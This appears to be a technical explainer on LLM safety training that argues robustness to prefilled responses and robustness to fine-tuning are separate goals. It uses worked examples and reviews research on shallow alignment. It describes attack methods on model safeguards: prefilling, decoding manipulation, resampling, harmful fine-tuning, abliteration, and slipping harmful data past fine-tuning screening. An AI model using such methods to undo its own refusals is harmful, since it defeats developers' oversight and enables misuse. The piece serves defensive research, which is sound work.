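# Robustness to prefilled responses and robustness to fine-tuning as separate goals for safety training

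## What an attacker controls: the response or the weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, until it predicts a very large body of text well. They then train it further to act as an assistant. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon.

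An attacker can undo the effect of safety training in two ways. One is to interfere with how the model produces an answer without changing its weights, for instance by writing the first words of the answer. The other is to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, until it stops refusing. A model that stays safe under the first kind of attack has inference-time robustness (inference means running a finished model), and one that stays safe under the second has fine-tuning robustness.

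Researchers have often treated vulnerability to prefilled responses and vulnerability to fine-tuning as two levels of one problem or two symptoms of it. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ranks attacks by how hard they are to defend against, with plain harmful requests the easiest, attacks on a model with fixed weights in the middle, and fine-tuning the hardest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces both vulnerabilities to shallow alignment, meaning safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few words of its answer. Both views suggest that a defence against one attack might also help against the other, but whether it does depends on what robustness to each attack requires.

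### How a model writes, and what a refusal is

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request $x$ and the part of the answer that already exists, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the answer and runs the model again. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the answer up to position $t$, the distribution for the next token is $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and the probability of a whole answer is the product over its positions:

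$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model normally writes $y_{<t}$, but the calculation in this formula is the same if someone else writes it.

A model writes a refusal token by token, like any other answer. Safety training makes refusals more probable, often by making a few stock openings very likely. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023, and found that 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. A model that "always refuses" therefore puts most of its probability on refusing openings and the rest on other openings.

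### Attacks that leave the weights alone

A **prefill** is text that someone places at the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues as if it had written it. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the attack formally. The attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens as a sequence $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model's own writing starts at position $k+1$:

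$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

where $P_M$ is the model's next-token distribution. The attacker usually picks an opening that implies agreement. The model never draws the tokens at which it would have refused, and after an agreeable opening a refusal is a much less likely continuation. The attack takes no optimisation and little skill, and most current models with downloadable weights still give way to it.

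**Decoding manipulation** changes the settings used to sample each token. Raising the temperature flattens the probability distribution, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Doubling it turns odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a refusing token into odds of about 10 to 1. Top-k restricts sampling to the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. An attacker who loosens these limits can get response openings that the default settings would have excluded.

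**Resampling** needs no special access. The attacker asks the same question many times and keeps the worst answer. If each try has an independent probability $p$ of yielding a harmful answer, the probability of getting at least one in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time will give at least one in 115 tries with a probability of about 69%. As a baseline for their prefill experiments, Struppek and colleagues sent each harmful request 115 times with no prefill. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with downloadable weights, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Some other models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next, refused far more consistently.

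Attackers can also change the wording of the request and leave the weights alone. Li and colleagues put such prompt attacks in the same class as prefills. The two are more alike than they look because, as Qi and colleagues point out, attackers usually optimise an adversarial prompt by searching for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. A prefill inserts that opening directly.

### Attacks that change the weights

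Fine-tuning shows the model pairs of requests and desired answers and adjusts the weights so that the desired answers become more probable. The quantity that it lowers is the **cross-entropy loss**, which adds up, over the tokens of the desired answer, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gave a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. A **gradient step** slightly adjusts all the weights at once, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest on a batch of examples.

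In **harmful fine-tuning**, the attacker trains the model on data chosen to remove its refusals. Very little data can be enough. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of test requests that it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% before the attack to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This is one small, old model, so the speed may not carry over to others.

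**Benign fine-tuning** uses the same procedure for an ordinary purpose, such as teaching a model a company's house style, and can weaken refusals as a side effect. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), an attempt at a common test for attacks on model weights, calls this accidental tampering and distinguishes it from malicious tampering. The two differ in intent and data, but both produce new weights, which may not keep the original refusals.

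To see what fine-tuning has changed, researchers compare the next-token distributions of the old and the new model with the **KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two agree everywhere, and it grows where $P$ puts probability on tokens that $Q$ makes unlikely. Suppose there were only two possible first tokens, one refusing and one complying. If the old model refuses with probability 0.99 and the new one complies with probability 0.99, the divergence at that position is about 4.5. Computed position by position, it shows where in an answer two models part ways.

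**Abliteration** fits neither group neatly. At each layer, the network turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Refusal depends heavily on one direction in that space. Abliteration deletes that direction, either from the activations while the model runs or permanently from the weights, and the model largely stops refusing. It uses no training examples, loss or gradient steps. Editing the weights leaves a changed model behind, as fine-tuning does. Editing the activations leaves the stored weights unchanged, as a prefill does, but it directly alters the model's internal computation, which a prefill cannot do. Hossain and colleagues count both edits as tampering, so they use "tamper resistance" somewhat more broadly than the many authors who use it to mean fine-tuning robustness. Abliterated models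 can also be used to write prefills. Struppek and colleagues generated most of theirs with one that anyone can download.

### The two goals

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights the developer released. The attack success rate $\mathrm{ASR}(\theta; s, d, n)$ is the share of harmful test requests that get at least one harmful answer in $n$ tries. The model has weights $\theta$ and sampling settings $d$, and each answer starts with the prefill in $s$ for that request.

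Inference-time robustness means that harm stays below some small level $\varepsilon$ at the released weights, for every opening in a set $S$, every sampling setting in a set $D$ and every number of tries up to a budget $N$:

$$\max_{s \in S,\; d \in D,\; n \le N} \mathrm{ASR}(\theta_0; s, d, n) \le \varepsilon$$

Fine-tuning robustness means that harm stays below $\varepsilon$ at every set of weights that an attacker can reach from $\theta_0$ within a training budget $B$. Call that set $R(\theta_0, B)$. The test here is an ordinary one, with no prefill, default settings $d_0$ and a single try:

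$$\max_{\theta \in R(\theta_0, B)} \mathrm{ASR}(\theta; \varnothing, d_0, 1) \le \varepsilon$$

Robustness to prefilled responses concerns the many ways an attacker can get an answer from a single model. Robustness to fine-tuning concerns the many models with weights close to the original's, when answers are drawn from each in the same way. The developer will see almost none of these models.

Both conditions need a limit on the attacker's budget. An attacker with unlimited tries will eventually get any harmful answer that the model gives positive probability, and one with unlimited training could overwrite the released weights entirely, undoing everything the developer did. The allowed prefills need a limit too, because a prefill might contain the complete harmful answer, which the attacker would then already have. Struppek and colleagues handle this by hiding the prefill from the judges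 that score the answers, so that only what the model adds counts as harm.

The set $R(\theta_0, B)$ needs a further restriction because fine-tuning can also damage a model's general ability. Hossain and colleagues found that some attacks that ignored this damage produced models that scored as very harmful but might be too degraded to help anyone do harm. They therefore count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% relative to the original.

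Nobody can compute either maximum, so testers try the attacks they can think of and report the worst result. This is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could reach, and how far it falls below the maximum depends on the testers' effort. Hossain and colleagues let a search program try 40 configurations for each pairing of a model with an attack. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which noted that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers could confirm only several hundred for the best defences.

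### Who can mount which attack

| | Resampling | Decoding manipulation | Prefill | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat user | yes, within usage limits | no | no | no | no |
| API user who may prefill | yes | often, within the provider's range | yes | no | no |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | yes | often, within the provider's range | only if the API allows it | yes, on data the provider accepts | no |
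| Holder of open weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An API lets other programs call a model that stays on its provider's computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Two of the largest providers have been reducing the access described in the middle two rows of the table.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling to skip preambles and force a fixed output format. According to Anthropic's *プロンプティングのベストプラクティス*, the Japanese edition of its prompting guide, the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models now return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer, while earlier models still accept one. The guide explains that better instruction-following has made most uses of prefills unnecessary, and it lists getting past needless refusals among the old uses. Anthropic's *Migrating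 to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* gives the same rule and adds that Fable 5.1 also runs safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request.

Control over sampling has also narrowed. On Amazon's model-hosting service, users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 can set either the temperature or top-p, but not both, according to the AWS documentation page *Request and Response*. For Fable 5.1, setting either one to a non-default value returns an error, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library that passes requests to many providers.

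Fine-tuning services let customers train a provider's model on their own examples, which the provider screens. The screening is imperfect, and Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that mix a small proportion of harmful data into ordinary data to get past it. OpenAI is now closing its own service in stages, on dates listed in its *Deprecations*. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

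A provider can make such changes quickly and can filter the model's inputs and outputs. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on either, because, as Struppek and colleagues note, a user who runs the model locally can switch the filters off. The model's training is then the only defense. An attacker with the weights can also combine attacks by fine-tuning the model a little and then prefilling its response, and a model that meets both conditions above could still fail against that combination.

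### Why attack success rates do not line up

The attack success rate depends on the requests, how many tries count as one attack, and the judge, which is now usually another language model that reads each answer and decides whether it is harmful.

Qi and colleagues used their 330 requests, spread over 11 kinds of misuse, with GPT-4 as judge. Struppek and colleagues used 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with two judge models. One judge grades how helpful an answer is to an attacker from 0 to 5, and the other labels it harmful or not. An answer counts as a success only if it scores at least 4 and is labeled harmful. This standard is strict for a single answer, but the attacker succeeds on a request if any one of 115 attempts works. A model that gives such an answer in 1% of attempts would score about 1% in a test with one attempt per request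 and about 69% in this one.

Li and colleagues report two figures for each attack: the non-refusal rate, which is the share of answers that contain none of a list of refusal phrases, and the unsafe compliance rate, which is the share that a judge model finds harmful. An evasive or muddled answer raises only the non-refusal rate. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is, so a result of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of requests succeeded. Increases in this score after tampering had correlations of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests, so the tests broadly agree on which attacks do damage but often differ on how much.

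An attack success rate of 80% in one paper and 60% in another does not show that the first model is weaker. Reliable comparisons come from a single study that uses the same requests, judge and number of tries before and after a defence, or under two different attacks.

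## Why neither kind of robustness implies the other

Developers can train a model to refuse at the start of a harmful answer or to stop partway through, and an ordinary refusal test gives both approaches much the same score. Their results differ when an attacker prefills the start of the answer or fine-tunes the model.

### Opening and continuation

Let $O$ be the event that a model opens its answer to a harmful request $x$ by going along with it, and $H$ the event that the finished answer is harmful. Then

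$$P(H \mid x) = P(O \mid x)\,P(H \mid x, O) + P(\text{not } O \mid x)\,P(H \mid x, \text{not } O)$$

The last term covers answers that open with a refusal and turn harmful later. It is usually small. Qi and colleagues forced refusing openings on the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, and its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The safety-trained version gave no harmful answers after any of these openings. Without that term, and with $a$ for the chance of a harmful opening and $c$ for the chance of a harmful continuation after one,

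$$P(H \mid x) \approx a\,c$$

The probability of a harmful response is $ac$, where $a$ is the probability that the model starts to comply and $c$ is the probability that it continues once it has started. If $a$ is zero, the product is zero whatever the value of $c$. A prefill sets $a$ to 1, which raises the probability of harm from $ac$ to $c$. An ordinary refusal test measures only the product, so it puts no limit on $c$ when $a$ is tiny.

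### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, a shallow model opens harmfully 1% of the time and then continues harmfully 95% of the time. A deep model also opens harmfully 1% of the time but then continues harmfully only 5% of the time. If $a$ is the probability of a harmful opening and $c$ is the probability of continuing harmfully after one, the resampling formula for $n$ independent tries becomes $1-(1-ac)^n$.

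| Chance of at least one harmful answer | Shallow model | Deep model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal use, one try | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| Temperature doubled, one try | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Normal use, 100 tries | 61.5% | 4.9% |
| Harmful prefill, one try | 95% | 5% |
| Harmful prefill, 100 tries | almost 100% | 99.4% |

(The temperature row treats the opening and the continuation as one yes-or-no choice each, and halves the log-odds of both.)

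Both models would pass a refusal test that allows 1% harmful answers. An attacker who only resamples needs 73 tries for an even chance of a harmful answer from the shallow model and 1,386 from the deep one. The deep model's 5% chance of continuing a prefill, shown in the bottom row, does not protect it against an attacker who can both prefill and resample. To keep the chance of a harmful answer under 5% over 100 prefilled tries, $c$ could be at most about 0.05%.

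Now let an attacker fine-tune both models on complete harmful answers. Each model has two parameters, the log-odds $u$ of a harmful opening and the log-odds $v$ of a harmful continuation, so that $a = \sigma(u)$ and $c = \sigma(v)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log a - \log c$, and a gradient step of size 1 gives

$$u \leftarrow u + (1-a), \qquad v \leftarrow v + (1-c)$$

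| Steps | Opening, both models | Continuation, shallow | Continuation, deep | Harm, shallow | Harm, deep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 95% | 5% | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 95.2% | 12.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 95.4% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 95.6% | 41.1% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 29.9% | 95.8% | 55.7% | 28.6% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 46.2% | 96.0% | 66.2% | 44.3% | 30.6% |
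| 6 | 59.5% | 96.1% | 73.3% | 57.2% | 43.6% |

After six fine-tuning steps, harm is about 57% in the shallow model and 44% in the deep one. The deep model started out 19 times safer, but from the second step on, its harm is roughly what the shallow model's was one step earlier. Its safe continuation adds so little protection because the attacker has to change the opening anyway, and the same steps also change the continuation. The loss also has the largest effect where the model is safest. In the first step, the deep model's continuation moves by 0.95 in log-odds, compared with 0.05 for the shallow model's.

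### What drives this result

The most important assumption is that the attacker's data contains whole harmful answers. The loss at each token uses the preceding tokens from the training example, so it trains the continuation after a harmful opening even though the model would hardly ever write that opening itself. The safe continuation would be an obstacle to an attacker who instead raised the probability $ac$ directly, by rewarding harm in the model's own answers. The gradient on the opening would then start at $a(1-a)c$, which is 0.0094 for the shallow model and 0.0005 for the deep one.

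The example also assumes that the two log-odds have separate parameters that learn equally fast. If the deep model's continuation parameter learned at a tenth of the speed, harm after six steps would be 5% instead of 44%. A defence could in principle create this difference in speed, but the deep model's good behaviour at release does not. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so learning a harmful opening could make the continuation easier or harder to learn.

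Making a model safer at release adds few fine-tuning steps to an attack, because each step moves a very safe parameter by almost one unit of log-odds. A continuation that is harmful one time in a million starts at log-odds of about −13.8 and passes even odds at the fifteenth step. The step size is arbitrary, so it is a coincidence that Qi and colleagues' attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat also took six steps.

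### Resisting fine-tuning without resisting prefills

A model is robust to fine-tuning if the product $a(\theta)\,c(\theta)$ stays small at every set of weights the attacker can reach, which can happen because either factor stays small. Suppose fine-tuning cannot change how the shallow model opens its responses. Its rate of harmful answers without a prefill then stays at or below 1% after any amount of fine-tuning, but a prefill still gets a harmful answer 95% of the time. Now suppose fine-tuning cannot change how the deep model continues after a harmful opening. Fine-tuning can teach it to open harmfully every time, but its rate of harmful answers never exceeds 5%, with or without a prefill. Both models pass the fine-tuning test, so passing it does not show that a model is robust to prefills.

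One could reasonably object that robustness to fine-tuning implies robustness to prefilled responses. An attacker who can fine-tune a model can teach it any opening, including the one a prefill would supply, so a model that stays safe after such training should also stay safe under the prefill.

The objection holds under a condition that can be written down. Suppose that harm stays below $\varepsilon$ at every reachable set of weights, and that one of these sets, $\theta'$, opens harmfully with probability $a(\theta')$. Then $c(\theta') \le \varepsilon / a(\theta')$. If learning the opening did not make the harmful continuation less likely than it was at the released weights $\theta_0$, the same limit applies to the released model:

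$$c(\theta_0) \le c(\theta') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{a(\theta')}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and a model has learned to open harmfully 90% of the time, a prefill would succeed at most 5.6% of the time. But if fine-tuning can make the model open harmfully at most 1% of the time, the limit is 500%, which places no constraint on how often a prefill succeeds.

The objection therefore depends on whether the attacker can reach weights that have learned the opening and kept the continuation. Defences against fine-tuning aim to prevent this. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen of them into two strategies, both of which weaken the objection. Anchoring tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all, which can keep $a(\theta')$ low. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but damages its general ability in the process, and testers who follow Hossain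 and colleagues then exclude the damaged model from the reachable set. Either defence can succeed without changing $c(\theta_0)$.

Unlike a learned opening, a prefill can also contain several sentences written for one particular request. To match it, a fine-tuned model would have to write an equally good opening for requests that were not in its training data.

The objection gets stronger as the attacker's budget grows, because with enough training almost any model will learn an opening. But current defences do not hold at such budgets. Zloczower and colleagues applied six of them to four open-weight models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data. All 72 defended runs produced a model more harmful than the released one, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within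 0.013 of the undefended one. One defence, VAA, did keep harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B-β at every checkpoint. Fine-tuning robustness strong enough to cover prefills would be a real guarantee, but most tested defences provide less, and at that level we can conclude little about prefills from the inequality.

### Why safety training settles on the opening

If shallow and deep models look the same in ordinary tests, it matters which kind training tends to produce. Qi and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting shallow ones. People who write example answers for training do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, those answers almost never contain a harmful opening to learn from.

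As a model learns to refuse from the start, training teaches it less about what to do after a harmful opening. If training lowers the expected harm $ac$, where $a$ is the probability of a harmful opening and $c$ is the probability of continuing harmfully after one, the gradient on the continuation's log-odds is $a\,c(1-c)$. In the worked example, the model initially opens harmfully 70% of the time and continues 95% of the time, so the gradient is 0.033. When harmful openings have fallen to 1%, with $c$ still at 95%, the gradient is 0.0005.

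Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a general version. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of safety training.) Young studies an objective that lowers expected harm while penalising KL divergence from the pretrained model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first $t$ tokens. The gradient of expected harm is then

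$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A token position contributes to the training signal only if the choice of token there changes how harmful the answer is likely to be. If the first $k$ tokens fully determine how harmful the answer is, every later position contributes exactly zero. Young calls $k$ the harm horizon. Better optimisation or more data would not help, because the objective does not reward changing later tokens.

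Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption. Their theorem assumes that after the first few tokens, the pretrained model can already predict the rest of a refusal or a harmful answer almost with certainty. Tokens that a model already predicts produce almost no gradient, so training on refusals, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, mainly changes the model's predictions at the early positions. When they tested this on 256 harmful requests, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the start but levelled off at around 0.5, which they describe as a soft version of the assumption. The theorem also requires the step size to shrink as the number of training steps grows. This caps the total change in the weights, so the theorem doesn't cover long training.

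Young also proposes a remedy, a penalty for failing to turn back at each position after a harmful start. For positions past the harm horizon the best response has a simple form. If the pretrained model would begin to turn back at position $t$ with probability $p_0$, the penalised model does so with probability

$$\sigma\big(\mathrm{logit}(p_0) + \mu\gamma^{\,t-1}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds of $p$, $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes it fade with depth. As an illustration, take $p_0 = 5\%$, $\mu = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The chance of turning back is about 93% at the tenth token and 33% at the hundredth. With $\gamma = 1$ it doesn't fade, and a large enough $\mu$ keeps it above any chosen level however long the prefill is, at a growing cost in divergence from the pretrained model.

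This result is the closest thing in the literature to a guarantee against prefills, and Young lists its limits. It covers only prefixes like those used in training, it needs a pretrained model with some chance of recovering, and it assumes that training can set the distribution at each position freely, which may not be possible in a real network with shared weights. The result also applies to only one set of weights. The penalty increases the log-odds of recovery at release, but harmful fine-tuning can then reduce them.

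### The Markov-chain analysis of depth

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* how far into an answer safety training should reach. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities depending only on the current state. Each state is the text so far, and some states are refusals. They model fine-tuning as a series of small additions to the matrix of transition probabilities. Each addition is a multiple $\alpha\gamma^t$ of a bias matrix $B$ that favours some moves over others, and $\gamma$ is below 1, so the additions shrink.

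Their main theorem gives conditions under which a refusal state becomes almost absorbing, meaning that the chain leaves it with probability at most $\delta$. The step size $\alpha$ must exceed a threshold, and the number of updates $T$ must satisfy

$$T > \frac{\log\big(\delta(1-\gamma)\big)}{\log \gamma} - 1$$

In Kao and colleagues' example, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, 65 updates are enough. This bound is loose because the proof sums the additions without keeping probabilities below 1. In the same example, the chance of staying in the refusal state would pass 1 within six updates, so they renormalise the matrix in their numerical experiments.

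Kao and colleagues note that $B$ can stand for a defender's preference for refusals or an attacker's preference for uncensored text. The bound on $T$ has no term for the model's starting probabilities, and the threshold for $\alpha$ depends on them only weakly. An attacker who swaps the signs, so that $B$ favours harmful states, therefore gets the same guarantee in the same number of updates, however safe the model was to begin with.

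The reversal requires dropping another of their assumptions, that a refusal state is absorbing from the outset. Taken literally, that assumption would rule out harmful fine-tuning by definition. It also fails for a model with fixed weights when someone else can insert text into its answer. Lyu and colleagues placed short harmful passages inside refusals, and two safety-trained models went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time.

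The same paper argues that several shallow models can make up for the lack of a deep one. If 20 models vote and their mistakes are independent, each can fail about 26% of the time and the majority will still fail less than 10% of the time. That could help a provider that runs all 20 on its own computers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run just one of them. The experiments were small. In the tests on Gemma 2B, with a one-billion-parameter model as judge, the average safety score was 0.42 after shallow training, 0.46 after deep training and 0.35 with neither.

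### Theorems on the loss of safety under fine-tuning

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the loss of safety behaviour by the amount of data behind each stage of training. The paper uses compression rate as a stand-in for training loss, because a model that predicts a text well can also compress it into fewer bits. When a small third dataset is added to the pretraining data and the safety data, the model's fit to both gets worse, but its fit to the safety data gets worse faster by a factor proportional to $k$, the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. If $k$ is 10,000, safety behaviour erodes thousands of times faster than general language ability.

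The proof assumes a vocabulary of two tokens, data that follow a Pareto distribution (a few very common items and many rare ones), and a model fitted to all three datasets together. The last assumption is the least realistic, because an attacker trains only on new data.

Ji and colleagues also report that models return to their pretrained behaviour faster the more deeply they were aligned, which they call rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares this to a spring, because deeper alignment takes the model further from its stable pretrained state and so strengthens the pull back. Depth here means more training on aligned data, whereas for Qi and colleagues it means more tokens into the answer. The worked example shows a similar effect for depth in tokens, with the deep model's continuation changing much faster than the shallow model's. The deep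 model is still safer at every step, which is consistent with rebound because rebound concerns how fast a model loses safety, not how much it has left.

Benign fine-tuning needs a different explanation, because its data contain nothing harmful. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the idea that safety depends on a small number of directions in weight space, along which a slight change does a lot of damage. Fine-tuning for an unrelated task should mostly miss them. But the direction of training changes as the weights move. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task at the start and $\nabla g$ its rate of change, then after training for a time $t$ the weights have moved by

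$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

Suppose the fine-tuning gradient $g$ has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but $\nabla g\, g$ does. Movement along those directions then grows as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. Damage is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$, and doubling the training does about 16 times the damage. If $g$ instead lies along the sensitive directions, as it would for harmful data, movement grows as $t$ and damage as $t^2$, so the damage is larger at the start.

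The result covers only early training and assumes that the released model is already perfect at the safety skill it covers. Springer and colleagues tested parts of it on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. When they trained all the weights, a score for how far fine-tuning moved along those directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones. The score did not work for LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training small add-on matrices. They did not test the curvature term behind the fourth-power law because it requires too much computation.

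The theory defines the safety skill as a set of inputs with ideal responses and does not refer to positions in an answer. An input can include a harmful opening, with a refusal as the ideal response. A model that handled every such opening perfectly would satisfy the theorem's assumption of a perfect starting point, so it would lose the skill in the same way if the other conditions held. This is the formal version of what happens to the deep model in the worked example.

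*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a bound in the opposite direction. The gap between a fine-tuned model and ideal safe behaviour is at most the gap before fine-tuning plus $L_s\,\epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_2$ is the limit on how far the weights may move and $L_s$ measures how sensitive safety is to movement near the starting point. A company can enforce such a limit on customers who use its fine-tuning service, but not on people who have downloaded the weights.

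## What measurements inside models show

Researchers can look for the split between opening and continuation by comparing, at each token position, a model with the pretrained model it came from. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and their results are the main source of the claim that prefills and fine-tuning exploit a single flaw. Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and later studies that repeated parts of the work on newer models got partly different results.

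### Divergence from the pretrained model

Qi and colleagues took their 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, a version that no longer refuses, write a harmful answer to each. They gave the safety-trained model and the pretrained model the same request and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. They then computed how far apart the two predictions for token $k$ were:

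$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \parallel \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

In this test, both models only predict the next token of an existing harmful text. A large divergence means that safety training has changed how the model reacts at that point, for example by making it break off and refuse. A divergence near zero means that the model would continue as the pretrained one would.

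In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, which is the evidence behind the term shallow alignment. The two hypothetical models from the worked example show how to read a curve of divergence across token positions. Suppose both came from a pretrained model that opens harmfully 70% of the time and then continues harmfully 95% of the time. Both have a divergence of 1.14 at the opening, but at the continuation the shallow model's divergence is 0 and the deep model's is 2.65.

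The experiment with forced refusing openings suggests why training might stop at the first tokens. The openings worked on pretrained Gemma-7B as well as on Llama-2-7B, cutting its harmful answers from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Fuller wording worked better. With "I apologize" the Llama model still gave 14.4% harmful answers, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it gave 2.1%. Pretraining has already taught these models how a refusal continues, so safety training can get a good score just by making the first few words likely. (The judge graded answers from 1 to 5 and Qi and colleagues counted only a 5 as harmful, so some of the remaining answers may have been partly harmful.)

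They then tested the consequence by prefilling the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answers and letting the safety-trained models continue. Attack success rose from near zero to over 50%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. Most of the protection disappeared within five tokens, as the divergence curve suggested. But even after forty harmful tokens, 43% of the answers did not get the top harm grade, so safety training probably had some effect at later positions too.

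The divergence curve is also measured on only one kind of text, an answer that is harmful from its first word. Lyu and colleagues turned refusals into harmful answers by inserting passages after the model had already been refusing for some time. They conclude that depth is "not the full primitive", because a model can refuse for many tokens and still follow a harmful turn. The curve would not reveal that failure.

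### Where fine-tuning changes the model

To see whether fine-tuning acts on the same positions, Qi and colleagues analyzed the attack in which six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. At each token position they measured the loss, the gradient size, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the released one. All three were largest at the first few tokens. The released model gives a harmful first word a very low probability, but after such an opening it would often have written the later tokens without any fine-tuning.

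Qi and colleagues infer that shallowness is likely a cause of the fine-tuning weakness too. Their measurements fit that inference, but they would also fit a model in which depth made little difference. The table below gives the divergences for the two models in the worked example, before and after six steps of harmful fine-tuning.

| | Opening | Continuation | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
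| Shallow: released vs pretrained | 1.14 | 0 | 0.95% |
| Shallow: fine-tuned vs released | 2.07 | 0.001 | 57% |
| Deep: released vs pretrained | 1.14 | 2.65 | 0.05% |
| Deep: fine-tuned vs released | 2.07 | 1.63 | 44% |

In the shallow model, nearly all the change from fine-tuning is at the opening, as Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2. In the deep model, fine-tuning changes both positions heavily, and the attack still works almost half the time. Change concentrated at the first tokens therefore shows that the attacked model was shallow, but not that a deeper model would have resisted the attack.

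Qi and colleagues also found the largest gradients at the first tokens when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, writing database queries and summarising dialogues, but for a different reason. Training as an assistant had made the model very confident in stock agreeable openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the examples in these datasets go straight to the answer. Correcting that overconfidence takes large updates, and Qi and colleagues hypothesise that these updates also affect the refusing openings at the same positions.

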